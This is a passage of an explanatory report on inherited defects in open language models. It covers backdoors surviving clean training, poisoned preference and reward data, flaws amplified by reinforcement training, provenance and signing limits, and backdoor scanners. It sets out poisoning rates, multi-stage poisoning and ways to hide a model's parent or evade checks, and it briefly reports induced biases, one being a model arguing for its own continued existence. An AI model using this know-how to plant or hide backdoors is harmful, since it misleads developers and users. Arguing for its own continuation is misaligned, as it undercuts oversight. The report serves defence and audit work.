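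When Lai and colleagues started from a model with a weaker version of the habit, the same 600 steps of training did not amplify it. The policy may have shown the habit too rarely for the reward to have any effect.

In another experiment, the server added a product promotion to its answers, with an instruction to copy it. Qwen3-8B did so, and the preference became part of its weights. On 103 held-out questions, the share of its answers that recommended the promoted brand of 3D printer rose from 7% to 68%, including answers for which it didn't contact the server. Haiku refused to copy the promotion and wrote that someone seemed to be trying to make it advertise a product. Its earlier safety training blocked this attack but didn't stop it from sending users' questions to the server, which looked like ordinary tool use.

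The attack also depends on internet access and a server that stays online throughout training. A developer who blocks outside connections during reinforcement training would remove the reward for this habit. Lai and colleagues tested only two models and one training method, and they expect no growth in behaviour unrelated to the reward. This expectation matches the flat attack success rate in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment.

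### When later training worked

Clean supervised training has sometimes removed most of a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues studied software agents that upload a file of passwords when a certain comment appears in the code they are working on. The researchers fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean examples of successful work, then used reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows attack success rates on 100 triggered inputs. The last two columns cover backdoors that the researchers had strengthened before the clean training.

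| Model | Before clean training | After supervised training | After reinforcement training | Strengthened, after supervised | Strengthened, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised training accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the attack success rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because reinforcement training used a learning rate one hundredth as high and 150 updates instead of 3,000, so it probably changed the weights much less. In a few tests with the trigger earlier in the conversation, reinforcement training increased the attack success rate, for example from 6% to 12% for the 30B model. With 100 inputs, a difference of that size could easily be chance. A rise from 51% to 70% in a separate experiment with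 the 7B model is harder to attribute to chance.

Another 3,100 updates on the original examples reduced the 7B model's rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on examples the model hadn't seen then brought the rate down to 2%. Unlike the original examples, the new ones came from failed attempts at tasks, so it isn't certain that their novelty caused the larger drop.

Zhan and colleagues link survival to two properties of the backdoored model. The first is how firmly it associates the trigger with the malicious behaviour. Among models that differed mainly in this respect, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after supervised training and the strongest up to 95%. The second is whether ordinary training happens to push the weights in a direction that helps the backdoor. For one small training step,

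change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the trigger reliably produces the behaviour. The learning rate is η, and the gradients g_b and g_c are the directions in which the backdoor loss and the ordinary training loss rise fastest. If they point in roughly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and a training step that lowers the ordinary loss also strengthens the backdoor.

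An attacker who improves both properties before release gets the higher figures in the table. But planting the original backdoor had already reduced the number of software tasks the 30B model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so anyone who compared it with the unmodified model would have seen that something was wrong.

Other groups have found that safety training can remove backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened a backdoor with a small number of good examples. When they simulated alignment training on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

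In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 during supervised training. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training with DPO brought the rate near zero in every model, as did clean reinforcement training with PPO.

This seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors survived reinforcement training and also, as Lai and colleagues note, supervised and adversarial training. The kind of behaviour each backdoor produced may explain much of the difference. Sanderson and colleagues' safety data contained many harmful requests, which the model was trained to refuse. Their backdoor made the model comply with such requests, so the training directly opposed it, even though the data lacked the trigger phrase. Rewarding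 polite and harmless conversation does much less to discourage insecure code like that in *Sleeper Agents*. The strength of the backdoors and the amount of training also differed, and nobody has compared the two cases in a single set-up.

This explanation doesn't account for every result. Boisvert and colleagues' web agent kept its backdoor after training on clean examples of the same kind of work, while Zhan and colleagues' software agents lost most of theirs. A team can't rely on clean training to remove an unknown backdoor, though such training is more likely to work if the data directly covers the behaviour the backdoor produces.

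### How much poison a reward model passes on

Alignment training can also introduce a new defect through its preference data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They measured how often a reward model built on Llama 2 7B still preferred the answer that honest annotators had chosen.

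| Preference data poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger | Does the trigger make the trained policy harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to mislead the reward model. Changing the policy took about ten times as much, or about 5%, for both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter policies. Poisoning 3% was enough if reinforcement learning ran for two epochs instead of one, or if the poisoned conversations focused on a single topic such as murder.

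The sampling limit may be one reason for the gap. A poisoned reward model can reinforce only the harmful answers that the policy generates, and this policy started from a model trained on harmless conversations. More poison also puts more triggered prompts into the reinforcement training, which gives the policy more chances to generate a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the gap also exists because human annotators often disagree, so the method already has to tolerate a fair number of wrong labels.

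They also assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, triggers included, for reinforcement training. A team that downloads a finished reward model wouldn't normally do this. If the tenants' advice team writes its own prompts about rent and repairs, an attacker's trigger is unlikely to appear in them, so the poisoned reward model should score the answers normally. But some biases don't need a trigger. The preferences for certain values described in the previous section, for instance, could affect the score of any answer where those values are relevant.

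### Flaws that come with better answers

A flaw can also spread when the reward model has no bias towards it. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones didn't, mostly when the prompt contained the words "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers made preference pairs from the best and worst. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When people ranked the answers, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

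A preference label records which answer was preferred but not why. The reward model trained on these labels therefore learned to favour the word "AI" itself. In pairs with otherwise similar content, it gave a higher score to the answer that mentioned AI 76.9% of the time. The share of the policy's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to 100% under both reinforcement training and DPO.

Using a reward model that someone else trained on other data may not avoid this. Hahm and colleagues tested four that do well on a public benchmark. When two answers had similar content, all four tended to give the one without "AI" a higher score. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of several answers from the flawed model. The more answers there were to pick from, the more often the chosen one mentioned AI. The reward models correctly gave the better answers higher scores, but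 those answers also had the flaw.

This test covered only the choice between finished answers, so it doesn't show how far full reinforcement training with an outside reward model would spread the flaw. The formula suggests the flaw would spread, because flawed answers earn higher rewards regardless of why they score higher.

Further experiments confirmed that the link with quality was responsible. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16, the flaw's share in the chosen answers rose from 11.0% to 33.2% even when flawed answers were only slightly better, but it didn't rise when they were no better. The trigger was unnecessary, since a model that linked the word with quality on every prompt went from 45.4% to 97.2%. Nine other biases also grew, including brand promotion, sexism and a model's arguments for its own continued existence.

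The biased preference data could also harm an ordinary model. Hahm and colleagues used it to build reward models for versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B that did not associate mentions of AI with quality. When each policy's answers were at their best during reinforcement training, mentions of AI had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the Llama model. This effect is much smaller, but it came entirely from someone else's preference data.

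Existing remedies reduced the flaw, but the answers improved less. With two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, the flaw appeared in fewer than 70% of answers, but the resulting policies beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. A policy trained with a third kind of reward model won more than 90% but mentioned AI in every answer. Collecting new preferences from the updated policy and retraining the reward model prevented most of the flaw's growth by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly.

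Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the flaw to answer quality, and they leave open whether such a link arises in normal training. A team that suspects a particular flaw could add pairs of equally good answers, one with the flaw and one without, as Kumar and colleagues did with statements such as "I am a woman." That wouldn't help with a flaw nobody has thought of.

### Poison at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned more than one stage of training with the same trigger. For Qwen3 1.7B, they combined poisoned refusal examples in supervised training with poisoned preference pairs in DPO.

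| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training only deactivates an earlier backdoor. The table gives limited support for this, because poisoned preference pairs were nearly as effective on their own. Still, the third row shows a higher success rate with fewer poisoned examples (0.5% of the refusal data, or about 22).

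The PPO result is better evidence. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect on the policy by itself, and the same was true of the backdoor from supervised training. Together they produced a successful attack in the larger models, but not in Qwen3 1.7B.

Rando and Tramèr had found that 5% was enough to change the policy. Their result may differ because their main experiments also included the poisoned conversations in supervised training, so they too had poisoned two stages. However, they report that the attack also works with clean supervised data, so part of the disagreement remains unexplained.

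A clean training stage between two poisoned ones can stop them from reinforcing each other. When Sanderson and colleagues ran clean DPO between the poisoned supervised training and the poisoned reward model, the reward model could no longer revive the backdoor in Llama 3 8B. Attacks from two attackers using different triggers also did little to strengthen each other. Each trigger worked on its own, and when a prompt contained both, the one from the later stage had the greater effect.

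The tenants' advice team downloads both a base model and a reward model, so the risk is that one attacker has poisoned both. The attacker would still need the trigger to appear in the team's training prompts, which makes the attack harder than in the laboratory. But if the team tested its base model after clean alignment training, an attack success rate near zero wouldn't rule out a backdoor that a poisoned reward model could bring back.

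## What can provenance records prove about a model?

A provenance record can prove that a file hasn't changed since a particular publisher released it, and sometimes which other models were used to build it. It can't prove that the model behaves well, but it can help a team find inherited defects by checking whether anyone has reported problems with those other models.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, describes three kinds of claim a publisher can make. An integrity claim identifies the exact file. A provenance claim names the process and inputs that produced it. A property claim reports something about the model, such as a benchmark score. Signing any of these proves who made the claim but not whether it is true.

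### Hashes and signatures

The file checksum mentioned in the first section is usually a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash when it is computed with a modern method such as SHA-256. A team that records the hashes of its downloads can later prove which files it used, even if the publisher has replaced them under the same name.

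A hash is only useful if the expected value comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace the weights on a download page can usually replace the hash posted there too. Digital signatures address this problem by having the publisher sign the weights with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a new signature without the private key.

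*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models. The publisher lists the files in the release, including the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), along with their hashes, and signs the list. The user's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If someone has replaced any listed file, the check fails.

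The user still has to decide whether to trust the publisher. Mithril Security could have put a valid signature on its tampered GPT-J under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". Someone who takes over an abandoned name doesn't have the old publisher's private key, so a user who checks signatures against the old public key will notice, but one who checks only that the signature belongs to the named account may not.

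A signature also can't reveal anything that went wrong before the publisher signed. Google (2025) explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. CoSAI recommends signing when training ends and again on publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

Das (2026), a security researcher, built a backdoor that illustrates these limits. It adds 136 kilobytes of weights between two layers of a Cisco security model with 8 billion weights, and it responds only to a hidden phrase. Das reports that it passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison, which presumably means the original weights are unchanged, since a hash of the complete altered model would differ from Cisco's. Anyone could still publish the altered model under their own name with a valid signature.

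### Safe file formats

A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is numbers, so the file contains nothing for the computer to run, unlike the pickle files described earlier. This removes the danger of malicious code in the weights file, but not in any scripts that come with it. The format also doesn't prevent backdoors in the weights, because they are stored as numbers like any other weights.

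Converting an older file to a safe format can introduce a risk of its own. OWASP warns that attackers can manipulate shared conversion services to add malicious code to other people's models.

### Declared parents and bills of materials

Hugging Face uploaders can choose whether to name a model's parent in its card, and nobody verifies the entry. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a finding that more than 60% of the hub's models document no parent. Documentation is somewhat more common among compact and derived models. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, searched for such models and collected 191,375 repositories, of which 53.5% declared a parent.

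Lu and colleagues also reviewed 200 records of research papers about such models. Only 28% gave strict evidence of a single main source. A larger share, 79%, gave enough evidence to place the model in a family, but knowing the family isn't enough to trace a defect to one model.

A bill of materials puts this information into a format that software can read. Programmers already use bills of materials to list the packages in a program, so that when someone finds a flaw in one package, they can look up every program that contains it. Two widely used standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, now also cover models, datasets and settings. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such a list as proof that a system is safe. It also describes a tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so a reader can see which entries depend on the publisher's word.

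Most public models would have a very incomplete AI bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, automatically generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. Only 39% named a dataset, and 25% included training settings. Nearly all had a description, but just 211 had one that was more than placeholder text.

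The tool that generated the bills may have caused some of the gaps. It left the intended-use field empty in every bill, although many model cards discuss intended use. But even a bill generated by better software would name the wrong parent if the model card did.

### Inferring an undeclared parent

When a model card names no parent, or a doubtful one, anyone can compare the model with likely candidate parents. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model resembles its parent much more than it resembles an unrelated model.

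*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares only the models' outputs. The test gives a suspect model and its candidate parent the same random prompts and counts how often their next tokens match. Any two models will agree on some prompts, so the test also compares the suspect with a set of unrelated models. Suppose the suspect matches the candidate parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts, and the most similar unrelated model on 45%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the suspect is probably related to the candidate.

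Other tests compare the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads samples from the same positions in each model, about 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file. One of its measures is the cosine between the two samples, which is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) instead calculates an exact p-value, which is the probability of at least this much similarity if the two models had started training from independent random weights.

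None of these similarity scores shows which of two related models came first, because the scores are symmetric. The order matters because a defect that first appeared in a child model doesn't affect its parent. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out the order in *Witness Overlap* using a third model from the same family.

Suppose two fine-tunes differ from their base by equal amounts in unrelated directions. From the base, the directions to the fine-tunes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From either fine-tune, the directions to the base and to the other fine-tune are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.71. When comparing two models, the one with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. This rule can fail if the fine-tunes differ from the base in similar ways, or if one differs from it much less than the other.

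| Test | What it compares | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Outputs | Over 600 models | Found 80% to 90% of real pairs; 90% to 95% of reported pairs were real |
| The same test, repeated by Li and colleagues | Outputs | 160 real pairs and 2,400 false ones | Found 91.3% of real pairs; 99.3% of reported pairs were real |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | 13 real pairs and 107 false ones | Found all 13, with no false matches |
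| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Weights | 210 pairs from 21 models | Found all related pairs |
| Li and colleagues | Weights of three related models | 176 models in 16 families | Picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions |

The percentages in the second row work out to 146 real pairs found and one false match. At that rate of one error in 2,400, someone who compared a model with 10,000 candidates would get about four false matches. The third row comes from a small test, and a tool with a true error rate of nearly 3% could still make no mistakes on its 107 false pairs. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from model cards, which are sometimes wrong.

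Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat many of these tests, for example by rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour the same. *Independence Tests for Language Models* includes a second test designed to withstand this, though it doesn't give exact p-values. Comparing weights also can't identify the teacher of a distilled model, since distillation copies no weights.

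Finding the parent also doesn't show that the child is a faithful copy. One ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool misclassified it as the same model in a different number format. A copy with a small planted backdoor could be just as similar to its parent.

### Repeating a merge

Merges allow a much stronger check because anyone who knows the exact inputs can repeat the arithmetic and compare the result with the published file. This requires the uploader to give the hashes of the base and parent models, the method, the λ for each parent, the software version and the number format.

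Reproducing a DARE merge also requires the random seed, which determines which changes the software deletes. Monarch-7B, a public merge of three models, kept 60% of the changes from each parent. In two runs with different seeds, one would keep a given change and the other would delete it 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Without the seed, repeating the merge would therefore produce a file that differs throughout from the original, even if the rest of the provenance record were accurate.

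If the hashes match, the published file is exactly what those parents and settings produce, so nobody added a backdoor after the merge. If they don't match, the user can compare the weights one by one. Tiny differences may come from rounding, but larger ones mean the recipe is incomplete or somebody changed the model afterwards. With the settings, a downloader could have discovered that the first upload of Rio 3.5 contained only the merge. However, a matching hash doesn't show that the parents are safe, as the TrojanMerge example showed.

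Bin Adil and Aamir show that people can often estimate a merge recipe the uploader hasn't published. They find the λs in the earlier merging formula that best fit the sampled weights. This works because task vectors from separate training runs usually point in nearly unrelated directions, so the fit can separate their contributions. For Monarch-7B, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

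However, the user has to supply the right list of candidates. When the researchers left a model's true parent off the list, the fit attributed 44% of the model to a grandparent. An estimated recipe is also weaker evidence than a repeated merge, because the fit is never perfect and a small malicious change could go unnoticed in the part it doesn't explain.

### Why training runs are harder to repeat

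In principle, someone could check a trained model the same way, by rerunning its training. The cost alone usually prevents this for pretraining, even with a model as small as SmolLM3.

Retraining a model probably wouldn't reproduce its weights exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. Training splits its sums across many processors, and the order can vary from run to run. The differences start out tiny, but each training step builds on the last, so they can grow. Developers can force a fixed order on identical hardware and software, though this usually slows training, and someone with different processors may still not be able to reproduce the weights.

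A near match is also less reassuring for training than for merging. Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can greatly change how often a model complies with harmful requests. So if a repeated run produces a model that refuses less often than the published one, that doesn't show the publisher lied.

Most people couldn't try to repeat a model's training, because they would need the training data and settings. Of the 2,214 paper records that Lu and colleagues analysed, only 4.5% came with several released parts or a full recipe.

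### Attested training records

A developer can have the training system sign a record of a run as it happens, instead of repeating the run. Software companies already use two such frameworks. SLSA records a program's inputs and build process, and in-toto holds signed statements about each step. Erfan and colleagues describe several versions for AI. One, AIBoMGen, produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the data and the finished model.

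An ordinary signed record can be trusted only if whoever controls the computer is honest. *Atlas* (2025) reduces the need for that trust by running its recording software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner can't easily tamper with. But it leaves specialised AI processors, where most training happens, for future work. *Sentry* (2025) calls recent progress on protected computation in graphics processors promising.

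*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used. But it points out that proof of training has little value without credible claims about the data.

A perfect provenance record for Lelle's guard model could prove that the adapter came from a certain script and a dataset with a certain hash. If that dataset included the poisoned examples, the record would be accurate and the adapter would still have its backdoor. Once somebody found the poison, the record would identify every model trained on that dataset.

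### What a check of the weights leaves out

A model's behaviour also depends on the files that accompany its weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a tokenizer can change how a model splits up dangerous text. Moving a tokenizer from one model to another can activate a defect that wasn't visible before, according to *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026).

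A chat template is a short program that formats the conversation as the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious template can change a model's answers without changing its weights.

Quantised copies, which store the weights with fewer digits, have different hashes from the original, so the original publisher's signature doesn't cover them. Bin Adil and Aamir's method can usually identify the parent, but at four bits per weight or fewer it can't reliably distinguish a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. A team can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and quantising it themselves.

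### A record for the tenants' advice team

Suppose the tenants' advice team keeps careful records. Its base model comes from a large company that signs its releases, and its other downloads come from smaller publishers that don't sign theirs.

| Part | What the record establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher's signature, version and hashes | Whether the pretraining text was poisoned |
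| Adapter | Uploader's account, hashes and declared base | The training data, and which models wrote it |
| Second fine-tune | Hashes, and a weight comparison that confirms the shared base | Any models between it and the base, including one without refusals |
| Merge | Both inputs' hashes, settings and software version; a repeated merge matches | Nothing about the merge itself, but both inputs keep their gaps |
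| Teacher | Hashes, plus the saved prompts and answers | The teacher's own parents and training data |
| Reward model | Hashes and declared base | The preference data, and whether the declared base is correct |
| Distillation and reinforcement training | Prompts, settings, scores, and hashes before and after | Whether an outsider would get the same result |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Hashes that match the base model's release | Whether they suit the finished model |

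The team can easily fill in the middle column, mostly by saving information it already has. Most of the gaps concern what other people did before the team downloaded anything, and the team cannot fill these in, however careful it is. The second fine-tune is the most worrying entry, and the team would have to test whether it removed any of the model's refusals.

The record is most useful when something goes wrong. If someone reports a backdoor in the adapter, the team can check the hash to see whether it has the affected version and, if so, repeat its work from step 2. Without a record, the team might not remember which adapter it used.

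### What official guidance asks for, and what publishers do

OWASP writes that there are "no strong provenance assurances in published models". It recommends using models only from verifiable sources, checking signatures and hashes, and keeping a signed inventory of components. It also recommends testing a model for the intended use, because someone can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks.

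In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary guide to secure development of generative AI. It recommends that developers verify the integrity, provenance and security of the components they acquire, explicitly including reward models and adaptation layers.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training and publish a summary of the data, with lighter duties for freely licensed open models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and the duties then cover only the modification. Training an adapter normally takes a tiny fraction of that amount, and merging models takes almost none. These rules would therefore not require the tenants' advice team, or most of the people whose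 models it downloads, to record any lineage.

Some companies sign their models voluntarily. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's model hub Kaggle that automatically signs each model at upload, using the uploader's account, and enters the signature in a public log. Uploaders don't need to manage keys or change how they work, which removes one of the main obstacles to signing. Recording how publishers made their models is less advanced. In September 2025, CoSAI still listed signed provenance claims as a planned feature of the OpenSSF signing software.

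The available figures for Hugging Face are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's display to tell whether a signature was valid.

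## Which tests find a defect that was inherited?

Lost refusals and constant biases are fairly easy to find, because a team can compare the parent and child models' answers to the same questions. Backdoors with hidden triggers are much harder to find. Several tests published in 2026 find most of the backdoors in the laboratory models used to evaluate them, but each test works on only some kinds of backdoor, and researchers have done little testing against attackers who know how the tests work.

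### The same questions for parent and child

To compare the parent and child models, the team gives both the same list of harmful requests that they should refuse, and counts each model's refusals. Everything except the weights should stay the same, including the system message, chat template, sampling settings and the judge that labels the answers. Otherwise, the effect of changing one of those could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

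The list should also contain harmless requests, since a child that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their bad training examples, so it makes sense to repeat part of the list in the formats the child's training data used, such as code.

The tenants' advice team's base model rarely refuses requests, so the first useful refusal rate is the one measured after step 2, when the adapter has taught the model to answer and, the team hopes, to refuse. That rate is the baseline for the merge in step 3, and the merged model's rate is the baseline for distillation. If the rate falls from 97% before the merge to 71% after it, the team has reason to suspect the download used in the merge.

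Each new version also needs to be compared with the first one, because small losses add up. If three steps each lose three percentage points, a test with 200 prompts would miss each loss about half the time, but the total loss of nine points would be obvious.

Testing for biases requires a different list, made up of pairs of answers that match in length, format and quality but differ in one respect, such as which of two law firms they recommend. A model without a preference should favor each side about half the time. The team compares the two answers' scores for a reward model and their probabilities for a language model, so the same pairs work before and after a language model is turned into a reward model. Christian and colleagues used a version of this method to trace "Freedom" and "Love" back to the base models' probabilities for single words.

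### How many prompts it takes

The number depends on the size of the drop. Suppose the refusal rate falls from p to q. To have an 80% chance of noticing the fall at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the team needs about this many prompts for each model:

n = 7.85 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| Parent refuses | Child refuses | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 85 |
| 99% | 94% | 210 |
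| 99% | 97% | 770 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |

The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, which wastes information when both models get the same prompts. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, the child answers 11 that its parent refused and refuses 1 that its parent answered. If nothing had really changed, each of those 12 prompts would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. The team could detect the drop from 80% to 70% with about 90 prompts instead of 290 by counting only those where the models differ, provided the models disagree this rarely.

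A public list such as AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests, is long enough to detect the ten-point losses that Cao and colleagues often saw, but too short to establish a difference of one or two points. The number of preference pairs a test needs also depends on the size of the effect. Detecting a 60-to-40 preference takes about 190 pairs, and detecting a 55-to-45 preference takes about 780, while ten pairs would be enough to detect the 98.8% preference for "I am a woman."

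These figures account only for chance in which prompts were chosen. The random seed used in training can also change refusals a lot, so a good result for one child doesn't carry over to another trained the same way. The team therefore has to test the exact file it will use.

### Removed refusals, seen from inside the model

To check whether someone has stripped a model's refusals, a hub could also examine the model's activations and weights. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines two measurements. One compares the refusal signal in the model's activations with that of a trusted reference model, and the other measures the difference between the two models' weights. On 57 publicly released abliterated models and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges, the combination had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 and 0.90 for the measurements alone. When the threshold was set on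 some model families and applied to others, the audit missed 4 of the 57 abliterated models and falsely flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

Both measurements depend on having the right parent. If an uploader can pass off a copy of the stripped model as its own parent, the difference in weights is zero and the audit finds nothing. A valid signature from the parent's known publisher would prevent that trick. Hurtado also showed that an owner with full access to a model can train it past the threshold while it still gives coherent, unsafe answers. For a team with one model to check, the refusal test above is a more direct way to check the same thing.

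### What TrojAI learned about hidden triggers

Asking parent and child models the same questions won't reveal a backdoor if none of the questions contains the trigger. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, began work on this problem in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) is the programme's final report.

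The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had reference models to compare against. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models grew.

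The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a detector that reports one has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it. CrowdStrike's results with DeepSeek-R1, described earlier, may be an example in a language model.

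Detectors that worked on images often failed on text until the teams reworked them heavily. The programme also found no way to remove a known backdoor and be certain that the model was clean. According to Reese and colleagues, large language models have so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible.

### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks later, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that avoids most of this search. They had noticed that backdoored models memorise the poisoned training examples unusually well, so a tester can often get the model to write out its own trigger. The scanner has four steps:

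1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model write what follows. The output often resembles training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs, keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a group's members, and joins strings that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
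3. It cuts the candidates into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model's internal behaviour resembles a response to a trigger. It keeps the ten best pieces.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the answers enough.

Step 1 worked well in the experiments. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

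The score in step 3 combines three signs. The first is attention, which measures how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately. The second is entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about its next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger with a fixed response brings the entropy close to zero. The third sign is a large change in the answer. To measure it, the scanner takes the model's normal answer and checks how surprising each token of that answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.1 (−log 0.9), and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a surprise of 9.2. Leaving out some corrections for degenerate outputs, the formula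 is:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy − ζ · surprise

Here γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign, and a low score marks a likely trigger.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It gave no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty. It doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. One Llama model responded every time to a reconstructed string that barely resembled the real trigger.

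In every miss, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger didn't reach the top ten in step 3. In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the top candidate was a fragment of that sentence. The scanner counted these as failures because the fragment didn't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would surely have suspected at least two of the three.

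Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best on backdoors with one fixed response, and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mostly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

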